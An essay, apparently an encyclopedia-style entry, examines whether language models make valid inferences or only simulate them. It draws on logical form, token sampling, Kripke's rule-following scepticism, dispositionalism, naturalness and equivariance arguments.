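# Do Language Models Reason Validly or Only Approximate Valid Reasoning?

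## What a valid inference is and how a language model produces one

An inference is a step from premises to a conclusion, and it is valid if no step of the same form has true premises and a false conclusion. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write out such steps in answers to everyday questions and in mathematical proofs. Their designers did not program them with rules of logic. A language model is a neural network whose numerical weights are adjusted during training so that it can compute how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. A model that completes one argument correctly sometimes gets another of the same form wrong. Philosophers and computer scientists therefore disagree about whether language models ever make valid inferences or only approximate them, and about whether their sentences can mean anything definite if their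 inferences are imperfect.

### Validity and logical form

The argument "If the valve is open, the tank drains. The valve is open. So the tank drains" has the pattern "if p then q; p; so q", where p and q stand for the two sentences that recur in it. Logicians call such a pattern the logical form of the argument. They call this one modus ponens, which the University of Minnesota Libraries' *Evaluating Deductive Logic* translates as the method of affirming.

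The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if and only if it has a form that makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The premises need not be true. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, the premises are that all toasters are made of gold and that everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and it follows that all toasters are time-travel devices. A valid argument with true premises is sound. If an engineer finds that the valve is stuck shut, the argument about the tank is unsound, but it can still be valid.

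Exchanging the second premise and the conclusion gives an invalid argument: "If the valve is open, the tank drains. The tank drains. So the valve is open." The tank may be draining through a crack while the valve is shut. The argument has the form "if p then q; q; so p", and logicians call the mistake affirming the consequent. *Vocabulary Describing Arguments* gives an instance with plainly true premises and a plainly false conclusion: if Socrates was a horse, he was warm-blooded; he was warm-blooded; so he was a horse. One such counterexample shows that the form is invalid, so any argument that depends on the form for its validity is invalid, even if its conclusion is true. People who judge a machine by its answers could miss this mistake, because draining tanks usually have open valves, and a machine that affirmed the consequent would often be right about them.

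According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, contemporary accounts hold that the conclusion of a valid argument must follow from its premises both necessarily and because of the argument's form. If Peter is the son of Greg's mother's brother, he must be Greg's cousin, but many philosophers deny that this inference is deductively valid, because it depends on what the family words mean. Similarly, a person may go straight from "the valve is open" to "the tank drains" because open valves generally drain tanks. That person produces the same words as someone who used the conditional premise, but relies on knowledge of plumbing instead.

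An argument's wording doesn't always determine its logical form. The Stanford entry treats its example of modus ponens as valid only if the terms keep the same meaning throughout. Suppose the plant has two valves, and the first premise is about the outlet valve while the second is about the inlet valve. The argument then has the form "if p then q; r; so q", which is invalid, even though the wording is the same. Words have a logical form only under an interpretation, so calling a text valid assumes that its words have a settled meaning.

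### Arguments, inferences and rules

In logic, an argument is an abstract object. McKeon (2021), in *Inference Claims as Assertions*, describes it as an ordered pair of a set of premises and a conclusion, and distinguishes it from the speech act of defending a thesis before an audience. The pair can be valid even if nobody ever thinks of it. An inference is an act in which someone or something moves from premises to a conclusion at a particular time.

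In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) argued that reasoning is a procedure for revising beliefs, and that no principle of belief revision corresponds directly to modus ponens. Modus ponens has no exceptions, but a woman who believes that the tank drains if the valve is open, and that the valve is open, should not always conclude that the tank drains. If she can see that the water level is steady, she does better to give up one of the two beliefs. Often there is also no point in drawing the conclusion, because a finite mind has no use for every trivial consequence of what it believes. So a language model that receives the two premises and replies that someone should check the gauge has made no logical error. It would make one if it denied that the conclusion follows, or if it presented as a consequence something that does not follow.

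Boghossian (2014) uses "inference" for reasoning in which a thinker starts from beliefs and ends by adding some or giving some up. In this sense, a system without beliefs cannot infer, and Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that it is controversial whether language models have beliefs. In a looser sense, an inference is any step from premises to a conclusion, whatever takes the step. The looser sense is a better starting point because it does not settle by definition whether machines can infer, though what a full theory of inference should add to it is disputed.

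An act can also accord with a rule without being an application of it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), a person who has written 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and continues with 12, 14, 16 acts in accordance with the rule "add 2". Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, points out that every action conforms to infinitely many rules, because it conforms to any rule that requires the action under a condition that happens to hold. Someone who writes "So the tank drains" on a Tuesday conforms to modus ponens and also to a rule that requires writing those words on Tuesdays.

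A more serious rival is a copying rule, which repeats after "So" whatever followed the comma in the first sentence. Copying and modus ponens give the same result on the argument about the tank. If the second premise becomes "The valve is shut", the copying rule still produces "the tank drains", which does not follow. This simple test distinguishes the two rules, but other rivals are harder to exclude. The philosopher Saul Kripke invented a rule, "quus", that agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. A person who has never added larger numbers has so far conformed to both rules.

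Following a rule must involve more than conforming to it, but philosophers disagree about what else it involves. Child (2024), in *Following according to a rule is FUNDAMENTAL to our language-game*, attributes to Wittgenstein the view that no one can give a non-circular account of what following a rule is, and Child sees nothing unsatisfactory in that. The terms "instantiate" and "simulate" mark the same contrast for machines. A system instantiates a rule if it actually applies the rule, and simulates the rule if it produces matching results without applying it.

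### How a model continues the example

Suppose we ask a model to continue the text "If the valve is open, the tank drains. The valve is open. So the tank". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's list with information from the tokens before it, weighted by relevance. By the upper layers, the list for the final "tank" can carry information about the earlier phrase "the tank drains", and perhaps about the second sentence repeating a clause of the first.

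The network uses the output of its last layer to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A separate procedure then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually with a setting called temperature that controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 in the example raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95. The chosen token is added to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. One would expect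 "drains" to have a high probability after "So the tank", and a full stop to come next.

No separate stage of this procedure checks whether the conclusion follows. The model performs the same operations on the invalid argument, where "open" may well be a probable ending too. Greedy decoding always gives the same text the same continuation. Jurafsky and Martin note that sampling can produce any token, though it seldom produces improbable ones. With sampling, the same model may therefore complete the argument about the tank correctly a thousand times and then get it wrong.

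A language model trained to predict words may still be able to reason. Millière and Buckner call the argument that it cannot reason because it only predicts words the redescription fallacy. That argument overlooks the later stages of training, in which developers adjust the model towards following instructions and giving answers that people prefer. It also mistakes the training objective for a complete description of what the system does. Training a network to predict the word after "So" favours whatever internal mechanism predicts that word well. A mechanism that applied modus ponens would predict it well, but so would many that did not, which means the training objective alone cannot settle whether the model reasons.

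Developers train reasoning models to write a chain of thought, an intermediate text that comes before the answer. Given the premises about the valve, such a model might first write that the opening sentence is a conditional, then that the next sentence affirms the first part of that conditional, and then state the conclusion. It still produces these sentences token by token, and each becomes part of the input for what comes after. Millière and Buckner report that models with a chain of thought can solve problems whose steps depend on one another and which a single pass through the layers cannot solve. Whether the answer depends on what the intermediate sentences mean is a separate question.

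### Text, function and process

Someone who calls a language model's inference valid may be referring to the text the model produced, the function it computes from inputs to outputs, or the process inside it.

The text is valid if the argument it expresses has a valid form, regardless of who or what wrote it. In this sense, a photocopier produces valid arguments when it copies them from a logic textbook.

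The function covers the model's responses to all inputs, including those nobody has tried. It matches modus ponens only if the model gives the right conclusion whatever sentences replace p and q. A correct text about a tank is a single point on that function. A model also accepts inputs only up to some maximum length, whereas modus ponens holds for sentences of any length, so even a flawless model would cover only a finite part of the rule. If the model samples its output, the function gives probabilities, which leaves open how rare wrong conclusions must be for the function to count as valid.

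The process is the chain of computations that leads from the premises to the conclusion. Millière and Buckner borrow a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea between computations that depend on the particular contents they deal with and computations that run the same way whatever the content. A model that has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" uses the first kind. Their example of a rule of the second kind is modus ponens. A process that merely associated open valves with draining tanks would be of the first kind.

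Even if a system's texts are valid and its function is correct, we can't tell from this what process it uses. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by searching a database for the user's words and returning a stored reply. If the database contained the correct conclusion for every pair of modus ponens premises up to a certain length, each text the machine returned would be valid and its function would be correct over that range, but it would only be looking up answers. Millière and Buckner point out that real models differ from Blockhead because they produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

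A model can also have a mechanism for valid inference and still write an invalid one. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that a model can form a general mechanism for syllogisms, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the network overrides it when the two conflict. Similarly, a model given "If the valve is shut, the tank drains. The valve is shut. So the tank" might apply modus ponens internally and still write the invalid conclusion "stays full", because tanks normally stay full when the valve is shut.

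### The question in two parts

The question of whether language models reason validly therefore involves at least two others. One is whether the model instantiates the rule or only simulates it. Another is whether there is a fact about which of several competing meanings the model's words have.

Whether a model follows a rule of inference and whether it means anything by its words are separate questions, at least at first sight. A student who affirms the consequent in an exam reasons badly but may still mean something definite by "if". A device could also rearrange symbols exactly as modus ponens requires although nothing settled what the symbols stood for. Some theories of meaning, however, connect the two questions. According to conceptual role semantics, an expression gets its meaning from the inferences it takes part in, and Millière and Buckner think it unclear whether the statistical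 correlations that a model learns instantiate such roles or merely simulate them. For anyone who accepts that theory, doubts about whether a model follows the rule also raise doubts about what it means by "if". Those who hold instead that a model's words inherit their meaning from the human texts it learned from can treat the two questions separately.

Millière and Buckner report that language models have become increasingly proficient at competition mathematics problems that require valid step-by-step proofs. By reading such a proof, a grader can establish that the text is valid. The proof is also good evidence about the function, since long chains of correct steps do not come about by luck, but it is weaker evidence about the process. Millière and Buckner argue that a system's performance is only defeasible evidence of its competence, because a model can be right for the wrong reasons.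 Its training data may have contained similar problems, or some shallow regularity may happen to correlate with the correct answers. They add that models which solve advanced problems can still fail on variations of simple trick questions, though most of the studies they cite for this date from 2023 and 2024 and are little evidence about the latest systems. Such failures also don't prove that a model lacks competence, since factors unrelated to competence can impair its performance.

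Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) draw on Kripke in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* to argue that success on any finite set of cases, even cases unlike the training data, does not by itself establish that a model has acquired the rule that governs the rest. Taken strictly, the argument also applies to people, so it gives no special reason to think that models lack the rule. Barman and colleagues do see a difference, because a community goes on correcting its speakers, whereas a model under test is judged only against a fixed record of judgments about fixed cases. The difference seems less sharp than they suggest, since developers also correct their models between releases.

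A correct proof is even weaker evidence that the model's words have determinate content. The grader reads "if", "prime" and "for all" in their ordinary mathematical senses and finds the proof valid. She would have reached the same verdict if the words had no definite meaning apart from the one she gave them. A program that checks proofs in a formal language gives a more reliable verdict, but it also applies rules that people chose for the symbols.

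## Whether physical facts can fix which rule a machine follows

Kripke introduced quus in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), where he develops an argument he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Quus gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. In the argument, a woman who has so far added only numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because she may always have used "plus" to mean quus. He says nothing in her past answers shows otherwise.

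The sceptic does not doubt her memory and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, he accepts that 68 and 57 make 125. He wants a fact about her that makes it true that she meant the sum and also justifies her in answering 125 now. She could reply that she learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic then suggests that by "count" she meant "quount", a procedure that agrees with counting on every heap she has encountered. If she explains counting by another rule, he can reinterpret that rule too.

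Nelson Goodman had earlier invented the predicate "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue from then on. Emeralds examined before that date therefore fit "grue" as well as "green". W. V. Quine raised a related doubt about translation. As McGinn notes in *Difficulties with Indeterminacy*, the doubt is about whether the word "gavagai" means rabbit or undetached rabbit part.

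### Kripke on machines

Kripke argued that engineers cannot settle which rule a calculator follows by opening it and tracing how it adds. He made the argument in a long footnote to his book and returned to it in lectures in 1984, where he spoke for himself and not for Wittgenstein. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets out the argument from a transcript of one of these lectures. Kripke's target was functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays, whatever it consists of. One version compares the mind to software. Carrying one in an addition may be the turning of a gear in a mechanical adder and an electrical pulse in an electronic one, so functionalists identify the step with neither. Kripke asked what makes either event a case of carrying one.

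Kripke's example was multiplication. Suppose a program multiplies if it gives the product of any two numbers. Real computers have bounded memory, and Kripke explained in the lecture that an automaton with bounded memory can add but cannot multiply in all cases. A Turing machine can, because it has unlimited storage, but it is an abstract program. Any physical device that runs the program sometimes makes errors and eventually breaks down. Its outputs therefore also fit "nultiplication", which gives the product for inputs below some enormous number N and zero otherwise. Burgess suggests setting N to a power of ten greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. That is too small, because ordinary computers multiply numbers with hundreds of digits, but a number with more digits than there are particles would work.

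Kripke argues that we cannot establish that a device multiplies by saying it would give the true product if it never malfunctioned. Burgess considers this the most important point of the lecture. To malfunction is to fail to do what one should, and physics since the seventeenth century has not dealt with what things should do. Physical facts may settle whether a device is malfunctioning as a run of a certain program, but not which program we should consider it to be running. A device that returns zero for an input above N is malfunctioning if we consider it a multiplier, but working correctly if we consider it a nultiplier. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner, 2011) describes the resulting circle, in which we must idealise a machine's behaviour to find out which function it computes, but must already know the function to idealise the behaviour.

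People easily overlook the question of whether physical facts alone fix which rule a machine follows, because the machines they know have designers who had a program in mind. Kripke asked his audience to imagine a machine that fell from the sky. He thought the human brain was in the same position, unless a god designed it and told us what it was for. A language model falls somewhere between a calculator and Kripke's machine. People built it for a purpose, but nobody wrote down the rule by which it gets from "The valve is open" to "the tank drains".

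### A device that stops at ten pulses

The computer scientist Edward Stabler heard one of Kripke's talks and claimed in reply, in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987), that a minor addition to the standard account of computation avoids the circle. His example was a conductor with an input point and an output point. If three voltage pulses go in, three come out. If n pulses stand for the number n, the device seems to compute the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives.

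Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, turns the example against Stabler. Suppose that the conductor can transmit at most ten pulses and that nothing comes out if someone sends in more. We can then define a rival function, quidentity:

q(n) = n if n ≤ 10, and q(n) = 0 if n > 10.

Ramos-Díaz's formula already gives 0 at n = 10, where the device still transmits all ten pulses, so the definition here starts the zeros at 11 instead. For an input of 11, identity gives 11 and quidentity gives 0. Engineers on Earth call the conductor an identity device with a small capacity. Ramos-Díaz imagines taking it, undamaged, to a planet where quidentity is the standard function and the inhabitants consider it a quidentity device in perfect working order. Its physical properties are the same in both places.

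The silence after eleven pulses could mean the number zero, no answer, or a breakdown. If it means zero, the device matches quidentity for every input and identity only up to 10. This doesn't settle whether it computes quidentity, because the number 10 stands for whatever limit a mechanism has, and the device will reach another limit when its conductor corrodes. Some other function agrees with quidentity on every input the device will have processed by then and differs from it on the rest.

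Ramos-Díaz's argument has four premises:

1. Physical mechanisms realise logical or mathematical rules.
2. If a mechanism realises such a rule, it does so solely in virtue of its physical properties.
3. Nothing can realise incompatible rules at the same time and in the same respect.
4. Physical properties alone cannot exclude incompatible rules.

He assumes premise 1 for the sake of argument and takes premise 2 to follow from physicalism, the view that everything is physical. He argues that premises 2 and 4 imply that a mechanism realising one rule also realises others incompatible with it. That contradicts premise 3, so he concludes that mechanisms do not realise rules solely in virtue of their physical properties.

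The argument moves too quickly from the claim that the conductor's properties fail to exclude quidentity to the conclusion that the conductor realises quidentity, since it may realise neither function. However, the argument works without that step. If physical properties were enough to make the conductor an identity device, they would also be enough to rule out its being a quidentity device, but according to premise 4, they cannot rule this out.

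The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4, which is easy to misunderstand. Quantum chance aside, a complete physical description of the conductor determines how many pulses would come out for any number that went in. Ramos-Díaz can accept this, but he denies that the description determines whether silence after eleven pulses is correct. A physicalist could define the rule as the complete pattern of outputs that the device would produce, and there would then be a fact about which rule it follows. But the device could never make a mistake, because whatever it did would be part of its rule, and a language model that affirmed the consequent would likewise be following its own rule.

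Ramos-Díaz extends the argument to brains, which are also finite and break down. He holds that people nevertheless follow definite rules when they reason, and concludes that the human mind cannot be purely physical. The philosopher James Ross similarly concluded that machines only simulate the rules that people apply. Someone less sure that people follow definite rules can accept Ramos-Díaz's conclusion about mechanisms, apply it to brains as well, and see no difference in this respect between people and machines.

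### Dispositions and normal operation

Dispositionalists hold that to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to answer with the sum. A person can have this disposition without exercising it, just as a glass that is never struck is still fragile because it would break if it were. But a person's dispositions are finite, since she would die before she could take in some numbers. They also include dispositions to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who systematically forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions fix what she means, 28 is the right answer for her.

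Stabler's definition was meant to deal with such limits. On his account, a system computes a function if its input states can be interpreted as the function's arguments and its output states as values, and if physical laws guarantee the right transitions between them. That is, in certain circumstances, the system would go from each input to the output that stands for the right value if it met the conditions of normal operation for long enough. The conductor would then compute identity because it would transmit eleven pulses if it kept operating normally.

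Following Buechner, Ramos-Díaz objects that "normal" has two meanings here. In the physical sense, a conductor operates normally if it behaves as we would expect from the laws of physics, as this one does when it falls silent after eleven pulses. In the other sense, it operates normally if it applies its rule correctly. That requires eleven pulses to come out only if the rule is identity, which is what Stabler set out to show.

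Simon Blackburn defended the appeal to dispositions by pointing out that a glass would break on Alpha Centauri, although no ordinary glass would last long enough to get there. In the same way, a person might be disposed to give the sum of numbers she will not live to consider. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian thinks the two cases differ. We can imagine the glass unchanged on Alpha Centauri, but to add the largest numbers a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks she therefore has the potential to become world champion. Kripke also argued that we have no idea how someone with a vastly enlarged brain would behave. She might go insane or start to follow a quus-like rule.

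Jared Warren has tried to describe normal situations without mentioning meaning, as those in which nothing, such as drunkenness or exhaustion, interferes with the person's general cognitive functioning. On his account, she means addition if she gives the sum in most normal situations and the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero as she answers more questions. But according to the encyclopedia, a person who meant some quus-like function and kept giving the sum by mistake would have the same disposition. To rule out this case, Warren would apparently have to specify that in normal situations the person means addition.

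A trained network operates normally, in the physical sense, when every chip carries out its arithmetic as specified. This excludes very few errors of reasoning. When a pocket calculator gives a wrong sum, an engineer looks for a fault in the hardware, but a network can write an invalid conclusion while all of its hardware works perfectly. Warren's condition also fits badly, because a model that samples its words and draws a wrong conclusion once in every thousand attempts will continue to err at about that rate however many questions it answers. Greedy decoding would remove the random errors, but no physical fact makes it the normal way to run the model.

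Developers can enlarge a network more easily than anyone can enlarge a brain, so they could test how it handles longer inputs. Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025) caution in *Filter Equivariant Functions* that a network trained on lists of up to 20 elements can still be expected to fail at some length, perhaps at 20,000 or well before. If an enlarged network departed from addition, a dispositionalist could say that addition was never its rule, or that the enlargement was a bad idealisation. She could choose the second answer only if she already knew that the rule was addition.

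### Simplicity, naturalness and symmetry

Many people's first response to Kripke is that addition is simpler than quus. Kripke replied that nobody has worked out how to measure this simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a standard that does not depend on human judgment. He held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things. Instances of adding are all alike in a way that instances of quadding are not. Quadding is "worse by a disjunction" because it does one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. On Lewis's view, if a person's use fits both, she means addition because it is more natural.

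Burgess compares this idea to cutting a diamond, where the cutter's taps are weak and imprecise but the crystal splits along one of its own planes. He admits that he can respond to the idea only with an incredulous stare. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people usually know what they mean without working out which hypothesis best explains their past use, and that David Lewis's theory makes this knowledge mysterious. That objection has less force for a language model, since we can ask which function a network computes without supposing that the network knows the answer.

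Naturalness does help with the pulse device. Two devices might both fall silent after ten pulses, one because its conductor overheats and the other because a counter opens a switch when the eleventh pulse arrives. The counter is a physical part that makes the device treat larger numbers differently, and the overheating device has no such part. It therefore seems reasonable to call the overheating device a limited identity device and the one with the counter a quidentity device. Ramos-Díaz could answer that someone might have chosen the conductor because it overheats, which would make overheating part of its proper operation. He would be right that the physical difference does not show what either device ought to do. But it gives us a reason to prefer one description to another that does not depend on the customs of Earth or any other planet.

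On this view, whether a network follows a rule depends partly on what it learned in training. It might have learned one mechanism that treats all conditionals alike, or a large collection of associations about valves, tanks and other familiar things. Modus ponens is a natural description of the general mechanism, but the most accurate description of the collection may be a long disjunction, and no natural rule may describe it even approximately. Researchers who look for such mechanisms sometimes find several explanations that fit the same network, so inspecting the network may not settle the question either.

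*Filter Equivariant Functions* gives a precise example of how structure can determine a function when finite data cannot. The paper studies functions that turn lists into lists, such as reversal. Knowing only that [2, 3] becomes [3, 2], we cannot tell what [2, 4, 3] should become. We would expect [3, 4, 2], but a quus-like function could reverse pairs and leave longer lists unchanged.

Lewis and colleagues impose two conditions. The function must be "map-equivariant", which means that changing each element in the same way, say by adding 1, has the same result before or after applying the function. It must also be "filter-equivariant", which means that deleting all the elements of some kind has the same result before or after applying the function. Suppose a function meets both conditions and turns [2, 3] into [3, 2]. By the first condition, it must swap the elements of any two-element list.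 When it is applied to [2, 4, 3], deleting 4 from the output must leave [3, 2], so 3 comes before 2. Likewise, deleting 3 shows that 4 comes before 2, and deleting 2 shows that 3 comes before 4. Lewis and colleagues also prove that such a function adds no new values and repeats every element equally often, which here means once, so the output must be [3, 4, 2]. The quus-like function breaks the second condition, because deleting 4 from its output leaves [2, 3].

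So a single example of length two fixes the function for lists of every length. Modus ponens has a symmetry like the first condition. If we replace the sentences throughout the premises, the conclusion changes in the same way. A network whose design guaranteed the right symmetries would not need to see every case in training.

Some regular rules do not meet these conditions. For example, a function that repeats the first element once, the second twice and the third three times is not filter-equivariant. Lewis and colleagues also concede that a sceptic could raise the same question about the symmetries. Tests can cover only finitely many lists, and a network that passes them may break the symmetries on longer ones. If developers build the symmetries into the network's design, they hold for every list it can process, though Lewis and colleagues expect this to be difficult with established techniques.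 Even then, the physical network will run out of memory, and saying that it would have respected the symmetries with more memory idealises it again.

### Selection and the training objective

Many organs seem to have a purpose that nobody gave them, and if natural selection can supply purposes, perhaps training can too. Burgess doubts that selection can. He distinguishes two meanings of "function": what a thing does and what it is for. The Jarvik artificial heart is for circulating blood because its inventor intended it to do that. A natural heart also circulates blood, but he argues that if it is only a product of selection, it is not for anything. Other philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, allow purposes without a designer. On their view, the heart is for pumping blood because hearts have survived by pumping blood, so a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning.

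If that view is right, it gives a physicalist a standard of malfunction that does not depend on anyone's interpretation, which Stabler's definition lacked. Training resembles selection in that developers measure a network's error on a set of examples and adjust its weights to reduce it, so the finished network has the weights it has because they did well by that measure. Since people choose the measure, the claim that training gives a network a purpose seems easier to defend than the same claim about evolution.

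The network's purpose may not be valid reasoning, though. The first stage of training rewards only predicting the next token. If a training text contains a fallacy such as affirming the consequent, the network does better by predicting the mistake. By this standard, a network would be malfunctioning if it wrote the valid conclusion where a careless writer would not have. In later stages, developers often reward answers that a person or a program has marked as correct, which brings the objective closer to validity, at least for the problems they set.

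The data cannot settle the rest, because selection works only on cases that have occurred. A rule could agree with modus ponens whenever the premises are shorter than the longest training example, and otherwise give the negation of the right conclusion. A network with that rule would have received exactly the same rewards as one that had learned modus ponens. Someone who believes in selected purposes could reply that training selects mechanisms, not lists of answers, and that a mechanism also works on new cases. This seems right, but it combines selection with naturalness, and it leaves open what the mechanism should do with inputs that are too long for it.

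### What designers intend

According to Ramos-Díaz, Kripke held that the intentions of a machine's designers help to determine which function it computes. Silence after eleven pulses is a limitation if the conductor's designer wanted an identity device, but a success if she wanted a quidentity device. People can learn her intentions from her design manual, or they may belong to a community that takes such intentions for granted.

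Designers' intentions can explain how a calculator has the function it has, but they cannot answer the general question for a physicalist, who holds that designers' brains are physical too. If physical facts cannot fix which rule a machine follows, they cannot fix which rule a designer has in mind either, and someone else would have to interpret her intention. Daniel Dennett accepts that nothing has meaning without interpretation. Ramos-Díaz thinks this is incoherent, and ends the regress of interpreters by holding that human minds are not wholly physical. A physicalist who wants to rely on designers must explain how their intentions came to have definite content. If she can find physical facts that do this for brains, similar facts might do it for machines, which would then not need designers to fix their rules.

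Designers' intentions do less to fix which rule a trained network follows than which rule a calculator follows. The designer of a calculator specifies the circuit that adds, whereas the developers of a language model specify an architecture and a training method, and training produces whatever process gets the model from premises to conclusions. The developers do want the model to reason well, and that aim gives us a standard for calling a faulty conclusion a mistake.

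A standard does not by itself make anything follow a rule. A calculator's makers intend it to add, but if it always displays 7, it does not add. Similarly, the developers' aims may settle which of a model's conclusions are errors without settling whether it reaches the right ones by applying modus ponens. The same applies to users' aims. If a novelist asks for a detective who reasons badly, the model does what she wants by affirming the consequent. Her request changes what counts as a good answer, but it would be odd to say that it changes the rule the network follows.

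### Correction by a community

Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything insane and intolerable, and he attributed a "sceptical solution" to Wittgenstein. On this account, Wittgenstein concedes that no fact about a person makes it true that she means addition, and instead describes when other people are entitled to say that she does. They may say so if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and if her wrong answers are not often bizarre, as 5 would be for 68 + 57. The practice is useful because people rely on each other to follow the same rules, as when a customer who asks for five apples needs the grocer to go on counting as she does.

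Kripke holds that we cannot speak of right and wrong in the case of someone who has always lived alone, because nobody can disagree with him and so whatever seems right to him is right. Blackburn answered that a community is in the same position, since whatever seems right to the community is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports his objection that a community is finite, so its members' combined dispositions fit a quus-like function as well as they fit addition. This is a serious problem for Paul Horwich, who holds that a community's dispositions constitute what its words mean. It is less damaging to Kripke's solution, which never relied on a community's agreement to pick out one function.

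Another objection does affect Kripke's solution. If sentences about what people mean do not state facts, they must have some other use, with conditions for using them correctly. The sceptic can then ask what makes one such condition the right one, rather than another that agrees with it until next year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian and others have argued on these grounds that the position is incoherent, because it requires the kind of fact it rules out.

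If we accept the sceptical solution anyway, we can say that a language model means addition by "plus" on the same grounds on which we say it of a neighbour, without looking inside either. Whether we keep saying so depends largely on the kind of mistakes the model makes. A slip in a long calculation looks like a human slip, but if a model proved a difficult theorem and then failed to draw the obvious conclusion about the valve, the mistake might be strange enough to make us withdraw the description. Barman and colleagues, among others, have tried to find out by experiment how often models make such mistakes.

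When a user tells a model that its conclusion does not follow, her objection becomes part of the text that the model continues, and the weights stay the same. Developers can use such objections in later training, but like other training data, they cover only finitely many cases. The objections are useful to the sceptical solution in a way that they are not to someone looking for a physical fact, because they show that people treat the model's conclusions as open to correction. On Kripke's view, that is much of what it is to treat someone as a follower of rules.

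### Two senses of "determine"

Scott Soames thinks that Kripke's argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "determine". *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?* (Boghossian 2015) summarises his objection. Kripke's sceptic reasons that if there is a fact about what a person means, either other facts about her determine it or it is primitive. He rejects both possibilities and concludes that there is no such fact. Soames replies that one set of facts may determine another a priori, so that someone who knew the first could work out the second by reflection alone, or only in the sense that the second could not have been different unless the first had been different too. For example, anything that is H₂O must be water, but nobody could have discovered this by thinking about the word "water".

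If Kripke has a priori determination in mind, Soames grants that physical and behavioural facts do not determine what a person means. But then Kripke has given no reason to deny that meaning is primitive, that is, that we cannot analyse it in other terms. If Kripke has the weaker relation in mind, he may be right that meaning is not primitive, but he has not shown that those facts fail to determine it. According to *Dispositionalism and Meaning Skepticism* (2001), Soames finds the same confusion in Quine's arguments.

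Boghossian agrees that Kripke failed to draw the distinction. He defends the more modest conclusion that if natural facts alone determine what we mean, then what we mean is indeterminate. He calls numbers too large for anyone to take in "inaccessible". Infinitely many functions agree with addition up to some inaccessible number and then differ from it. Boghossian maintains that no natural fact about us picks out addition from among them, even in the weaker sense of "determine". He also raises a separate difficulty for identifying meaning with a disposition, since nothing can explain itself, and the fact that a woman means addition helps explain why she is disposed to say "125".

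Soames's distinction also bears on Ramos-Díaz's fourth premise. The people of Earth and of the other planet attribute different rules to the same conductor, but this does not show that both attributions are equally good. A physicalist can say that the conductor's physical properties make one of the two peoples wrong, even though nobody could deduce this from a description of those properties. Ramos-Díaz replies that this begs the question, because it assumes that physical facts determine rules. His objection has some force, but he also begs the question if he infers from the disagreement alone that no physical fact decides it. Still, the physicalist has more left to explain. Chemistry explains why H₂O behaves as water does, but nobody has a comparable account of why a piece of metal that falls silent after ten pulses should have identity as its rule.

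A trained network could be in the position Soames describes. Its weights, its training and the way people use it might together determine that it applies modus ponens, even though no one could derive this from them. Boghossian's difficulty about explanation looks easier to meet for a network, provided we do not identify the rule with a disposition. If training has produced a mechanism that treats all conditionals alike, that mechanism explains why the network is disposed to write "drains". It is harder to say what makes it a mechanism for modus ponens rather than for a rule that differs only on premises too long for any computer to store.

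### The premises a physicalist can reject

Physicalists who want to maintain that machines follow rules have their best chance in disputing premise 4. They can say that physical facts do exclude quidentity, either because identity is more natural or because the facts necessitate it in some way that we cannot work out. The first answer commits them to the view that some mathematical functions are more natural than others independently of how we think about them, and the second to a necessity that they cannot explain. Neither commitment seems obviously unacceptable, but so far neither answer gives us a way to decide a disputed case.

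Denying premise 2 helps them little, because it means saying that something non-physical helps to fix the rule. Some philosophers do say that facts about meaning are basic and do not reduce to anything else. Kripke called this desperate, because it leaves the nature of such facts mysterious. His critics reply that lacking a theory of something is no reason to doubt that it exists. If the basic facts vary independently of physical ones, physicalism is false, and we would have no way of telling which machines had them. If they never do, physical facts determine them in the way Soames describes, and the dispute returns to premise 4.

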